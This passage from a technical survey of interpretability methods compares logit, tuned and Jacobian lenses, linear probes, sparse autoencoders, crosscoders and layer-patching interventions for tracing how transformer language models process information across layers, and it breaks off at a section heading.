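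Curth and colleagues measured the total probability of fourteen family words, such as "mother" and "nephew", at the last token of each story. In every model there is a layer roughly two-thirds of the way up from which the logit lens gives these words very high probability. The exact depth varies by family. It is earliest in Phi-4 and latest in the Qwen 2.5 models. Since the architectures are similar, Curth and colleagues suggest that training puts different amounts of pressure on the residual stream to stay aligned with the output vocabulary. (They also used the lens to compare easy and hard stories.)

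In almost all the models, the probability of the family words dips again in the last few layers. The entropy of the distribution, which is high when probability is spread over many tokens, falls and then rises. Curth and colleagues suggest that the last layers may be correcting overconfidence. Phi-4-Reasoning is an extreme case. On the longest stories, the lens reached up to 50 per cent accuracy at intermediate layers, but the model's final accuracy was 10 per cent. Its final top token was often a blank line to fill in, perhaps because it was trained on prompts in a different format.

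An answer's probability can fall in late layers because another token's logit rises, without any layer removing the answer. Suppose only two tokens matter and their logits are 4 and 0. The leading token has a probability of 98 per cent. If later layers raise the other logit to 3 and leave the leading token's at 4, the leading token's probability drops to 73 per cent. A study has to report logits as well as probabilities to distinguish removal from this kind of competition.

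### Early guesses and later refinement

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) applied the tuned lens to GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They cut off Wikipedia paragraphs at random points and recorded the top-ranked token at every layer. In Pythia-6.9B, one of the ten most frequent tokens in the corpus ranked first in more than 75 per cent of cases after the first layer, but in about 33 per cent of final predictions. By the last layer, the model had replaced about 80 per cent of these frequent early candidates and almost all of the rare early candidates.

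Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine": early layers predict common words because they have little context, and later layers replace these with words that fit the context. The logit lens gives the opposite result on the same models, with most top-ranked tokens in early layers coming from outside the thousand most common. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens's known failure in early layers, and point out that the group of rare tokens is by far the largest.

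The tuned lens also has a problem in early layers. Gurnee and colleagues found that over the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, the lens's matrix is effectively the identity. When they removed the bias, its readouts became almost the same as the logit lens's. The tuned lens's advantage in predicting the output at these depths therefore came from the bias, which is the same for every input. A lens like this would produce frequent words whatever the hidden state contained.

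Gupta and colleagues tested whether their lens was biased towards frequent tokens. They found that the average probability it gave each token in early layers matched that token's average probability at the final layer. But a lens that ignored its input would also pass this test if it was trained to minimise average KL divergence, because the best single distribution to give for every text is the average of the final distributions. Gupta and colleagues also argue that a biased lens would favour frequent tokens at all layers, but a lens trained this way falls back on the average only where it can extract little from the hidden state, which is most likely in early layers.

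In a more convincing test, they retrained the lens with the contribution of "the" to the training loss cut by a factor of 1,000. A lens that ignored its input should then rarely have ranked "the" first, yet in Pythia-6.9B "the" remained the second most common top choice in early layers. The fifth of early candidates that survive to the end also suggests some use of the text, since "the" makes up only 4 to 5 per cent of the corpus and choosing it every time would rarely be right. Early hidden states therefore probably support crude predictions based on frequency. This doesn't show that the model itself makes such guesses, because later layers may not use the prediction that a trained lens can extract.

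In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, determiners such as "the" first reached rank 1 at around layer 5, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. Determiners may get there earlier partly because they are easier to predict and partly because of the lens's same default to common words. A lens that put "the" first at every early layer would be right from the start whenever the model ended up predicting "the".

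This objection applies less to facts, because names are rarely among the most frequent tokens. When the correct answer was one token, it first became the top prediction at about layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama 3 8B. When the answer was three tokens, such as "New York City", the first token became Pythia's top prediction at about layer 27, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. The model predicts each token in a new forward pass that includes the tokens before it. "City" is easy to predict after "New York", so the model may not need to recall the fact again.

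In the tuned lens's predictions on multiple-choice questions, the permitted answers (A, B, C and D) rose to the top ranks in roughly the first half of the model. In the second half of Pythia-6.9B, the leading option kept changing. This apparent oscillation does not show that the underlying scores rose and fell by much, because tiny changes are enough to reorder four options when their scores are nearly equal.

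Gupta and colleagues checked the two phases without a lens. While a model answered an exam question, they replaced its hidden state with one from a task of labelling film reviews as positive or negative. The model still answered with a letter when they made the replacement in an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they made it in a later layer. In GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 2 7B, this change happened at about the depth that the tuned lens had indicated. In Llama 3 8B, the lens placed the change too late because it ranked words such as "neutral", which was not a permitted answer, among the top choices.

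### A middle band of concepts

The readouts described so far concern the next token. Gurnee and colleagues built the Jacobian lens to find concepts that a model is using but not about to output. They mostly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 and numbered its layers from 0 to 100, so layer 38 is 38 per cent of the way up.

In roughly the first third of the model, the readouts are noisy and mostly uninterpretable. From about layer 38 to layer 92, they contain concepts that are often neither part of the input nor the next word. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens ranks "spider" highly at intermediate layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the "spider" component of the hidden states with the "ant" component, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. In the last few layers, the readouts switch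 to the token the model is about to produce.

A copying task shows all of this at a single token. The model had to think about citrus fruits while copying a sentence that contained the word "crookedly". At the fragment "ook", intermediate layers gave words such as "fruit" and "thinking", and "orange" ranked first over a range of layers. The final layers gave "edly", which completes the copied word.

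Several statistics change at about the same two depths. The share of positions where the lens's top token matches the model's next token is near zero through most of the early layers, rises slowly through the middle band and jumps at the end. In the middle band, the scores are more concentrated on a few tokens, and the same concept tends to rank highest from one position to the next. This continuity disappears at the end of the band, as the scores shift toward each position's own next token.

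All these statistics come from the Jacobian lens, so a failure of the lens in early layers could produce the lower boundary. To check, Gurnee and colleagues blended the embeddings of two country names in varying proportions and placed the blend in ordinary sentences. They then measured where each hidden state lay on the line between the states for the two pure names. In early layers the position followed the proportions of the blend, but from about layer 38 it jumped to one country or the other. This measurement does not use the lens, and it is good evidence that the model's processing changes at that depth. It does not show that earlier layers lack concepts, and they leave open whether those layers hold content that the lens cannot read.

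Of the four patterns, the concepts in the middle band most resemble a *local signal*, since they appear after the early layers and disappear before the last. But the evidence that they disappear comes largely from rankings, and "orange" can fall in the ranking because "edly" has overtaken it, even if no layer has erased anything. For the concepts to be a true local signal, later layers would have to write against them. The concepts also make up a small part of the hidden state. The few dozen token directions active at a time account for at most 10 per cent of its variance, so their removal might be hard to detect in the geometry of the updates.

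### Three numbers on their way through the layers

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it correctly answers with 49. The steps are 4 + 17 = 21, 21 × 2 = 42, and 42 + 7 = 49. The researchers recorded the rank of each result in the Jacobian lens at the last token of the prompt.

The numbers 21, 42 and 49 do not appear in roughly the first third of the model. All three rise in rank together in the lower part of the middle band. Their ranks separate around layer 71, where 21 reaches rank 1. About eight layers later, 42 replaces it, and 49 reaches rank 1 only in the final layers. In patching experiments, the model's answer depended on the intermediate results at the same depths.

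The numbers thus appear in the order of the calculation, unlike the entities and answers in *Layer-Order Inversion*. Their joint rise in the earlier layers is harder to interpret. The model may already have rough versions of all three results, or those layers may merely raise the ranks of numbers in general. Only one token can hold rank 1, so 21 must lose that rank when 42 reaches it, even if the component for 21 stays in the residual stream at full strength.

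### Does a rising readout mean a growing signal?

A model might represent "Paris" at layer 20 by a component of length 4, at right angles to the unembedding direction for "Paris", and then at layer 30 replace it with one of the same length along the unembedding direction. The logit lens's raw score for "Paris" would jump from 0 to 4, even though the information was already present at layer 20. Projecting onto the old direction would show a local signal that ends at layer 30, while projecting onto the unembedding direction would show one that starts there and persists. Belrose and colleagues call this kind of change representational drift, and warn that it makes the logit lens hard to interpret even where the lens appears to work.

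A concept's logit-lens reading can grow across layers even when no layer strengthens the concept, and measurements in Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest that this effect is large. Both the logit lens and the Jacobian lens assign each token a direction in the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues measured the cosine between the two directions for each token and averaged it over the vocabulary. The average rises from near 0 at about layer 38 to around 0.7 some twenty layers later, and approaches 1 at the end. If a concept's component along its Jacobian-lens direction had a constant length, the projection of that component onto the logit-lens direction would therefore grow from almost nothing to about 70 per cent of that length over those twenty layers.

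Tracking a signal across layers requires reading every layer in the same way. The logit lens does this, apart from normalisation, but it does not correct for changes in how layers represent information. The tuned and Jacobian lenses correct for these changes by applying a different matrix at each layer, so a rise in their scores can come from the matrix as well as from the hidden state. None of the three can establish on its own that a signal accumulates.

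The choice of lens also changes the depth at which an answer seems to form. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' examples, the model must identify Mars and then give its colour. With the Jacobian lens, the top-ranked token is "color" in the lower part of the middle band, then "Mars" and then "red" as depth increases. The logit lens gives "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but fragments such as "vah" below layer 58. The tuned lens ranks "red" first from layer 38 onwards. Judged by the tuned lens alone, the model would seem to determine the colour before identifying the planet.

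Gurnee and colleagues repeated the comparison on six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate concept. They counted how often the concept appeared among a lens's top tokens at any layer. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets, beating the logit lens modestly on two and substantially on the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on the two sets where the next token was only a full stop or a line break. However, the tuned lens predicted the next token best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens did worse at this than even the logit lens through most of the model.

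A LessWrong post, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, found that the Jacobian lens scored worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. By Gurnee and colleagues' own account, a test that rewards predicting the next token would favour the logit lens, so such a result need not contradict their claims. GPT-2 is also far smaller than the Claude models, and Gurnee and colleagues do not know how the middle band depends on model size. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports that the core claims replicated on Qwen 3.6 27B. It describes the comparison of lenses as persuasive but says that some of the other results may not carry over between models.

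### What an averaged Jacobian measures

Gurnee and colleagues justified the Jacobian lens mainly by its results. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, ask what the average represents mathematically. Let f(h) be the average final hidden state at the current and later positions, as a function of the present hidden state h. The straight-line approximation to f with the smallest mean squared error has the slope

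S = Cov( f(h), h ) · Cov(h)⁻¹

where Cov stands for covariance. Finding S takes only pairs of inputs and outputs. The Jacobian lens instead averages the local slopes of f. Integration by parts connects the two. If p(h) is the probability density of the hidden states, then under mild conditions

average Jacobian = −E[ f(h) · (∇ log p(h))ᵀ ]

where E stands for the average over hidden states. For a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, ∇ log p(h) equals −Σ⁻¹(h − μ). Substituting this gives exactly S. With normally distributed hidden states, the average Jacobian is therefore the best linear readout of the model's future states. With other distributions the two can differ.

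The average local slope of a function and the slope of its best-fitting straight line can be far apart, even when the input h is a single number. Let f leave positive values unchanged and turn negative ones into 0. If h is normally distributed around 0, half the local slopes are 1 and half are 0, so their average is 0.5, and the best line also has slope 0.5. If h instead lies very close to −1 three quarters of the time and very close to 3 the rest of the time, its average is still 0, but the average slope is 0.25 and the best line runs from (−1, 0) to (3, 3), with slope 0.75.

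Yan and colleagues identify two sources of error when a linear map predicts a model's final hidden states from those at an earlier layer. The first is that hidden states are not normally distributed, and massive activations are one obvious reason for this. The second is that a linear map cannot fit a nonlinear relationship. In Qwen3-8B, both errors shrink as the layer approaches the output, and the paper offers this as an explanation for the noisy early readouts. The explanation fits the evidence, but it concerns how well a linear map can predict the final states, and leaves open whether early layers contain concepts that a better method could read.

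The best linear predictor may not be the right standard either. Gurnee and colleagues prefer averaged Jacobians because these track the effects of a hidden state, while a map fitted to predict the output can use any correlation and skip the intermediate steps. On that view, a gap between the average Jacobian and S may be part of why the lens is useful.

To see which positions dominate the average, Yan and colleagues also measured the squared size of the Jacobian from the earlier to the later position in each pair. A small fraction of pairs accounts for most of the total. Many of these link a position to itself or to its near neighbours, so the average gives more weight to the next few tokens (the "short horizons" of the title). Others involve particular positions that influence many later ones or are influenced by many earlier ones, which Yan and colleagues connect with "sparse concepts".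 The lens therefore mainly reflects nearby positions and a few special ones, even though the formula covers every later position.

Yan and colleagues then rebuilt the lens for Qwen3-8B from only the 20 per cent of pairs with the largest Jacobians. The average number of layer-and-position combinations with the intermediate concept in the top ten rose from 18.7 to 22.1. With only the top 1 per cent of pairs, it fell to 16.5. Removing the links from each position to itself weakened next-token prediction, as expected, but also reduced the count to 15.0. Next-token predictions and intermediate concepts are therefore harder to separate than the pattern of positions suggests. They describe the work as in progress, and a higher count does not show that the additional readouts are correct.

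### Concepts longer than one token

All three lenses score single tokens. "Blackmail" takes more than one token in Claude's vocabulary, so the Jacobian lens can show only the fragment "black". "Photosynthesis" shows up as "phot". A concept may also fail to match any token. Gurnee and colleagues suspect this explains some of the cases in which replacing one concept with another did not change the model's answer. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) later used Jacobian lens directions to track expressions of doubt in a model's reasoning, and had to drop every term longer than one token.

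Gurnee and colleagues propose two extensions. For the *template lens*, they took about 12,700 common words and had Claude write short passages that each stop just before the word would appear. They average the hidden states at the ends of the passages for a word w and compute

direction for w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ · (μ_w − μ)

Here μ_w is the average for w, μ and Σ are the mean and covariance over all the passages, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant that stabilises the inverse. The justification is an identity for normal distributions that Yan and colleagues also use. If hidden states were normally distributed, this direction would approximate the average effect of the hidden state on the probability of w.

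On 126 questions whose intermediate concepts were one to four tokens long, the template lens performed about equally well at every length, while the Jacobian lens got sharply worse with longer concepts. But the template lens sometimes gives the final answer in early layers, as the tuned lens does. This is further evidence that directions fitted to predict the output tend to skip intermediate steps. Researchers also have to choose the template lens's vocabulary in advance, and each word takes a few hundred forward passes.

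The *oracle lens* removes the restriction to a fixed vocabulary. One trained model proposes short phrases for a hidden state, and another turns each phrase into a direction. A weighted sum of these directions can then approximate the state. In a conversation about a painkiller overdose, the lens produced a phrase about the dose being toxic before the model being studied began its reply. In Claude Haiku 4.5, the phrases accounted for 31 per cent of the variance in the hidden states, after rescaling. The method needs much more compute because it requires training two additional models.

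Unlike a list of tokens, a phrase can also express how concepts relate. A readout that lists "spider", "legs" and "eight" shows that the three concepts are present, but not whether the model has connected the number to the legs.

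## Probing layers for what they encode

A lens can only return words or phrases, so researchers train a probe on labelled examples to test whether a hidden state encodes other information, such as whether an addition involves a carry.

They run the examples through the model, whose weights stay fixed, and save the hidden state at one token position after each layer. The usual linear probe is a logistic regression. For a property with two values, it turns a hidden state h into a probability:

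p(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Training adjusts the vector w and the number b until the probabilities match the labels as well as possible. Accuracy on new examples measures how well a flat boundary in the space of hidden states separates the two groups. A simpler method skips the training and sets w to the difference between the two groups' average hidden states.

Probe accuracy often rises with depth, although no layer can add information about the text. For example, the prompt "17 + 25 =" already determines whether there is a carry. Layers can only move this information to the position the probe reads and put it into a form a linear probe can use.

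### Three probe designs

| Design | What the probe at layer l reads | What a rise at layer l indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | h(l), with weights trained for that layer | The property is easier to read here than one layer below |
| Shared | h(l), with the same weights at every layer | The layer moved the hidden state along the probe's direction |
| Cumulative | A weighted mix of h(0) to h(l) | The layer offers something that the earlier layers did not |

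Cumulative probing comes from Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*. They studied BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words and sees the text on both sides of the gap. They saw two problems with separate probes: information may be spread over several layers, and later layers may discard it. Their probe for layer l therefore reads

mix(l) = γ · ( s₀·h(0) + s₁·h(1) + … + s_l·h(l) )

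The weights s are positive and sum to 1, and the probe learns them along with the overall scale γ. Each layer gets credit for the improvement it brings:

gain(l) = score(l) − score(l−1)

expected layer = Σ l·gain(l) / Σ gain(l)

If layer 1 adds 10 points, layer 4 adds 5 and layer 10 adds 5, the expected layer is (10 + 20 + 50)/20 = 4.

In the 24-layer BERT-large, parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). The gains in probe performance were mostly largest in layers 1 to 7, which Tenney and colleagues attribute to easy cases that need only shallow statistics. The order holds only on average. For example, in "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto a place, then changed the label to an organisation (the sports team) after identifying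 it as the thing being smoked.

A cumulative probe, which reads every layer up to a given one, cannot detect that information has disappeared. If layer 3 writes a signal and layer 10 deletes it, the probes for layers 10 and above can still read it from layer 3, so a deleted signal and a persistent one produce the same curve. Separate probes, which each read a single layer, can help tell the two apart. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) trained both kinds for every layer of two BERT models. Where the cumulative score stays high and the separate score falls, the layer has either lost the information or made it harder to read.

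Only the shared probe tracks a signal in the sense used so far, because its score, w·h + b, changes by exactly w·u(l) at layer l. With separate probes, as with the tuned and Jacobian lenses, both the hidden state and the way it is read change from layer to layer.

Probes trained separately at each layer can reach the same accuracy whether later layers preserve, rewrite or strengthen a signal. Suppose layer 1 writes +3 along some direction for "yes" and −3 for "no". Separate probes reach 100 per cent accuracy at every layer if the later layers leave this signal unchanged, but also if each one deletes it and writes it again along a new direction. A probe trained on layer 1 and reused at later layers distinguishes these cases, because its accuracy drops to chance at layer 2 only if the signal is rewritten. Separate probes also stay at 100 per cent if later layers add to the signal, since accuracy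 cannot rise further even if the signal grows from 3 to 30.

Probe performance can be nearly flat across depth. In *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), a study of reasoning and memorisation, separate probes had an almost perfect AUROC at all 28 layers. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Directions taken from single layers started at about 0.99. Such high scores in the first layers suggest that the two groups of prompts already differed in their wording.

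### Does the direction stay the same?

Numbers in the input keep nearly the same form across most layers. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, trained probes to read integers from 0 to 999 out of hidden states. Since models represent numbers in a wave-like form, the probe matches the hidden state against a set of learned sine waves. In the 1B version of Llama 3, a probe trained on one layer worked well on nearly all the others, except the first and the last. In six models, probes trained on all layers but one were close to 100 per cent accurate on the omitted layer when it was an intermediate one. The single-layer result is stronger evidence that the form stays the same, because a probe trained on many layers could have learned several formats at once.

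The directions that encode more abstract concepts seem to change across layers. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) computed a direction for each of 17 concepts at each layer of 29 models by taking the difference between two group averages. Henry then divided each model's depth into regions around the layers where the two groups were furthest apart. The directions at the start and end of a region had an average cosine of only 0.285. Estimation error cannot explain this, since repeated estimates at the same layer had a cosine of about 0.970.

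Layers can produce a turn of this size by adding to the earlier direction without rewriting it. The difference between group averages is a running sum, and each layer adds the difference between its average updates for the groups. If the original component stays intact and later layers add a component 3.4 times as long at right angles to it, the cosine between the old and new directions is also 0.285. Projecting the later difference onto the earlier direction, without first rescaling that difference to length 1, would distinguish addition from rewriting. Henry also uses absolute cosines, so a complete reversal would count as no change.

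Some directions are stable within a range of layers but change between ranges. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) tested the probe from each layer on every other layer. Layers 2 to 17 formed one loose group and layers 29 to 59 another. Probes transferred well within the later group but poorly between the two groups.

In *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically*, Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues (2026) used Greek sentences whose relative clauses had either the standard word order or a rarer one with the verb first. A probe trained on layers 20 to 31 of an 8B model scored below chance on earlier layers and classified 99.3 per cent of the rarer sentences as standard. They conclude that late layers recode the rarer order towards the standard one.

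The 99.3 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the probe also labelled 98 per cent of the standard sentences as standard. A badly placed threshold could make the probe give nearly every sentence the same label without any change of direction. The below-chance AUROC is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the threshold. But the probe used only four summary statistics of the hidden states (mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis), and word order was barely decodable in the last layers, so the result doesn't establish that a direction in the residual stream reverses.

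### Addition in Llama 3 8B

Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, trained separate linear probes on all 32 layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct. The prompts had the form "Calculate: 45 + 23 = ", and the probes read the last token before the answer. The final row of the table comes from the logit lens.

| Quantity | Layers at which it becomes readable |
|---|---|
| Form of the expression (larger number first, smaller first, or both equal) | Nearly 100 per cent by layer 14, even on four-digit numbers after training on two-digit ones |
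| Carries in the ones, tens and hundreds places | Rise from about layer 14, nearly 100 per cent by layer 19 |
| The sum, out of ten consecutive possibilities | Rises from layer 8, sharply around 16, nearly 100 per cent from 19 |
| Each digit of a three-digit sum | High and stable only after about layer 25 to 28 |
| Correct answer token ranked first | First occurs between layers 23 and 31, most often at 30 |

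Yan divides addition in the model into four stages: recognising the structure, computing the result, representing it as digits, and preparing the output. The order suggests that the model calculates sums instead of recalling them.

The gap between computing the sum and representing its digits may come partly from the data. The ten sums in a group, such as 500 to 509, share their first two digits, so the sum probe only has to identify the last one. It does this by layer 19, well before the digit probes can identify the last digit reliably. The sum probes had 4,000 examples from one narrow range, while the digit probes had 1,000 examples covering all three-digit sums. With more data, the digit probes might have worked at earlier layers.

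Some of the signals also become harder to read in later layers. The expression's form is easiest to read at about layer 10 for two-digit numbers, and probe accuracy on carries in the hundreds place dips after layer 20. Later layers may be removing these signals or adding other material that obscures them, but separate probes cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

### Decodable information need not be used

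Yan acknowledges that the model may not use the information that the probes decode. It might compute the sum without using the carries, which would then be decodable only as a by-product. Persistence makes this problem worse. If layer 12 is the last layer to use a signal and nothing deletes it, a probe at layer 30 will still detect it.

A different objection is that a probe's high accuracy may not mean the representation is rich, because the probe may be powerful enough to learn the task itself (*Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, 2022). For example, a probe for parts of speech could memorise which words are nouns.

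Control tasks test for this. Researchers give every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "cat" might always be in class 7 and "run" in class 2, and train the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Nothing in the model's training would lead its hidden states to encode the random labels, so the probe can succeed only by recognising words and memorising their labels. Selectivity is the difference between the probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task. A probe that scores 97 per cent on parts of speech and 95 per cent on random labels has a selectivity of 2 points, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about what the model encodes. A simpler probe that scored 94 and 60 per cent would have a selectivity of 34 points and provide stronger evidence.

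Shuffling the labels of individual examples is a much weaker control. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports a probe that reached 99.2 per cent at layer 26, while probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near 50 per cent at every layer. But shuffled labels follow no rule that could carry over to new examples, so even a very powerful probe would score about 50 per cent on them. This control can reveal errors such as overlap between training and test data, but not a probe that computes the answer itself instead of reading it from the layer. The study's other test is more convincing. Probes trained on texts that only implied a time frame also worked on texts that stated one, so they had not just learned particular words.

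A baseline at layer 0 also helps by showing how much the tokens alone reveal. Tenney and colleagues found that 89 per cent of part-of-speech labels were already correct there. None of these remedies shows that the model uses the information a probe finds. In the study of time preferences, the probe worked best at different layers from those where changing the hidden state most affected behaviour. A linear probe can also miss information that later layers read in a nonlinear way.

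### Do hidden states know more than the output?

A model might also encode whether an answer is correct without using that information. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) averaged the difference between the hidden states for correct and incorrect answers to 50 multiple-choice questions. They used this average as a direction and scored new answers by projecting their hidden states onto it. For comparison, they also scored each answer by the probability the model gave its text, adjusted for length.

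The direction was more accurate in all five models, which had 1 to 8 billion parameters. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, accuracy rose by 10 to 32 percentage points. On TruthfulQA, where many wrong answers are popular misconceptions, it rose from 29–40 per cent to 72–81 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain more information about correctness than the output reflects.

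The comparison favours the direction, which was learned from 50 labelled questions, while the probability score used none. Putting the same questions and answers into the prompt would have been a fairer baseline. The directions also depend on the task. Those for science questions, biology and TruthfulQA were mostly close to right angles to one another, with cosines of at most 0.31, so each may partly reflect how correct answers are worded in one question set. When a model wrote five answers to each trivia question, choosing among them by the science direction gave 35.3 per cent accuracy, against 36.0 per cent for its default answer and 46.7 per cent for a perfect choice. The study thus supports the narrower claim that, for short answers in a fixed format, the hidden states contain usable information that the probability score misses.

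The layers chosen as best lay at 56 to 70 per cent of depth in all five models, but the study tried only settings from 60 to 90 per cent, so earlier layers might have done just as well. (In the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B, the 60 per cent setting falls on layer 9, which is 56 per cent of the way up.) For Llama 3.2 1B, the selection procedure chose layer 9, with an accuracy of 44.7 per cent, although layer 12 reached 53.2 per cent. The models therefore agree less closely than the range suggests.

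### Why middle layers can beat the last

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested the hidden states of every layer as general-purpose summaries of texts on 32 classification, clustering and ranking tasks. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average advantage was between 2 and 16 per cent, and the best layer was often near the middle.

They explain this as a balance. Early layers keep too much detail about the exact wording, and the last layers specialise in predicting the next token. In between, the model has discarded noise but kept the meaning. To measure compression, they put the hidden states of a prompt's tokens into a table Z, take the eigenvalues λ of ZZᵀ, which show how the variation is spread over directions, and compute an entropy:

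entropy = −Σ p_i · log p_i, with p_i = λ_i / Σ λ

In Pythia, this entropy dips sharply in the middle layers. An image model that predicts its input piece by piece also shows a dip, but BERT, which doesn't predict tokens from left to right, does not.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues traced the apparent collapse in Llama 3 8B to massive activations, which could be a less interesting explanation for the valley in entropy. If 100 tokens have hidden states of length 10, all at right angles to each other, the entropy is log 100, or about 4.6. If the first token's length rises to 3,000, the entropy drops to about 0.01, even though the other 99 tokens have not changed. The advantage of the middle layers doesn't depend on this entropy, but the case that compression causes that advantage is weak.

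The claim that the last layers specialise is easier to defend. Clustering and ranking tasks compare hidden states directly, without a trained probe, so a layer scores well when meaning accounts for much of the difference between texts. A last layer that still encodes a text's topic will score badly if most of the variation concerns the next token.

### How long does a learned feature last?

Probes can find only the properties that researchers have labelled. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and describes each hidden state with a few of them:

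z = Sparsify( ReLU( E·h + b ) )

ĥ = D·z + b′

The encoder E determines how active each feature is, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and Sparsify keeps only the strongest activations. The decoder D contains one direction per feature, and training minimizes the difference between the reconstruction ĥ and h. With a dictionary for each layer, researchers can look for the same feature in neighbouring layers.

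Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, traced where features originate in the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B. They compared each feature's decoder direction with the decoder directions of features in the previous layer's residual stream and in the current layer's sublayer outputs. A close match in the previous layer's stream suggests that the feature was carried over, while a match only in a sublayer's output suggests that it is new. Origins were often unclear up to about layer 5. After layer 18, few new features appeared, and most features were carried over from the layer before.

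Few studies report how many layers a feature lasts. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) does so for a transformer trained on gene activity, not language. In that model, 98.2 per cent of first-layer features lasted three layers or fewer, and only 2 to 3 per cent of features at any layer had a match in the next. These figures may understate how long features last, because separately trained autoencoders can divide the same content into different features, making a persistent signal seem to end.

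Training one dictionary on all layers avoids having to match features between dictionaries trained on separate layers. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024), when activity was added up over many tokens, individual features tended to be active at several layers, more so in larger models. A feature could still be active at layer 5 for one token and at layer 9 for another, without persisting across both layers for either token.

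A *crosscoder* also has one set of features for all layers, but gives each feature a different direction at each layer:

z = Sparsify( ReLU( E₁·h(1) + … + E_L·h(L) + b ) )

ĥ(l) = D_l·z + b_l

A crosscoder has a separate decoder direction for each layer, so it can follow a feature whose direction changes across layers. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders on eight middle layers of four small models and measured each feature's spread in two ways. Both measures add up a value for each layer and divide the total by the largest of those values, so the spread ranges from 1 (a single layer) to 8 (all layers equally). The first measure uses the length of the feature's decoder direction at each layer, and its average was above 7. The second uses how much the feature's activation changes when each layer is removed from the crosscoder's input, and its average was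 about 2. For example, if removing one layer changes the activation by 60 per cent and removing each of the other seven changes it by 10 per cent, the spread is 130/60, or about 2.2.

The figure can be low even if features last more than two layers, because the encoder can read a signal that persists unchanged through all eight from any one of them and ignore the rest. When Demou and colleagues tied the layers' weights and randomly hid layers during training, the second measure roughly doubled, although the language models were the same. In Gemma 2 2B, the features with the widest spread then responded to concepts such as US states (6.9), and those with the narrowest spread responded to digits and punctuation (1.0).

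A *cross-layer transcoder* uses features in the input of one feed-forward sublayer to reconstruct the outputs of that sublayer and all later ones. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains that single-layer dictionaries tend to learn the same feature repeatedly, while a cross-layer transcoder can represent it once. In Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that most features that did not match a single neuron had over 80 per cent of their decoder length in later layers. For a group of neuron-like features in late layers, the share was about half.

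This share tends to be high for early features because they have many later layers to write to. In a 16-layer model, a layer-4 feature that contributed equally to layers 4 to 16 would have a share above 90 per cent. The transcoder also reconstructs what sublayers write, not what the residual stream contains, so a signal that one layer writes and the rest carry forward unchanged would need no decoder weight in later layers. A high share therefore suggests that later sublayers keep writing in response to an early feature, and these contributions may strengthen, cancel or transform the original signal.

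## Removing, reordering and patching layers

Probes and feature dictionaries can find a signal that no later layer uses. To find out what a model relies on, researchers alter part of a forward pass and compare the output with that of the unaltered pass. If the output changes, it depended on the altered part. If the output stays the same, it may still depend on that part, because the rest of the model also responds to the change and may compensate for it.

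### Five interventions

| Intervention | What researchers change | What they want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping | Layer s adds nothing, and all later layers run on the altered stream | What do the later layers and the output lose without layer s? |
| Local subtraction | One later layer receives its usual input minus u(s), and nothing else changes | Does that layer directly use what layer s wrote? |
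| Swapping | Two neighbouring layers run in reverse order | Does either layer need the other's result? |
| Erasure | One token's hidden state after layer l becomes an average over many texts | Does the model still need this token's information above layer l? |
| Patching | One hidden state comes from a run on another prompt | Where is the information that distinguishes the two prompts? |

To measure how skipping affects later layers, Csordás and colleagues run a prompt twice, the second time without layer s, and compute for each later layer l

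relative change = ‖u(l) − ū(l)‖ / ‖u(l)‖

where ū(l) is the update that layer l writes in the disturbed run. The result is 0 if the layer writes the same update as before and 1 if it stops writing altogether. They take the maximum over tokens and prompts, since some late layers may matter only rarely. A low maximum is therefore good evidence that a layer had little influence on the texts they tested, but a high one may come from a single token.

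Skipping a layer mixes its direct and indirect influence on later layers. If layer 9 uses layer 5's output, and layer 20 uses layer 9's output, then skipping layer 5 also affects layer 20. Local subtraction separates the two kinds of influence because the change does not spread beyond the layer being tested. In Llama 3.1 70B, this method showed that layers that build directly on each other are not necessarily close together.

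### Patching a family story

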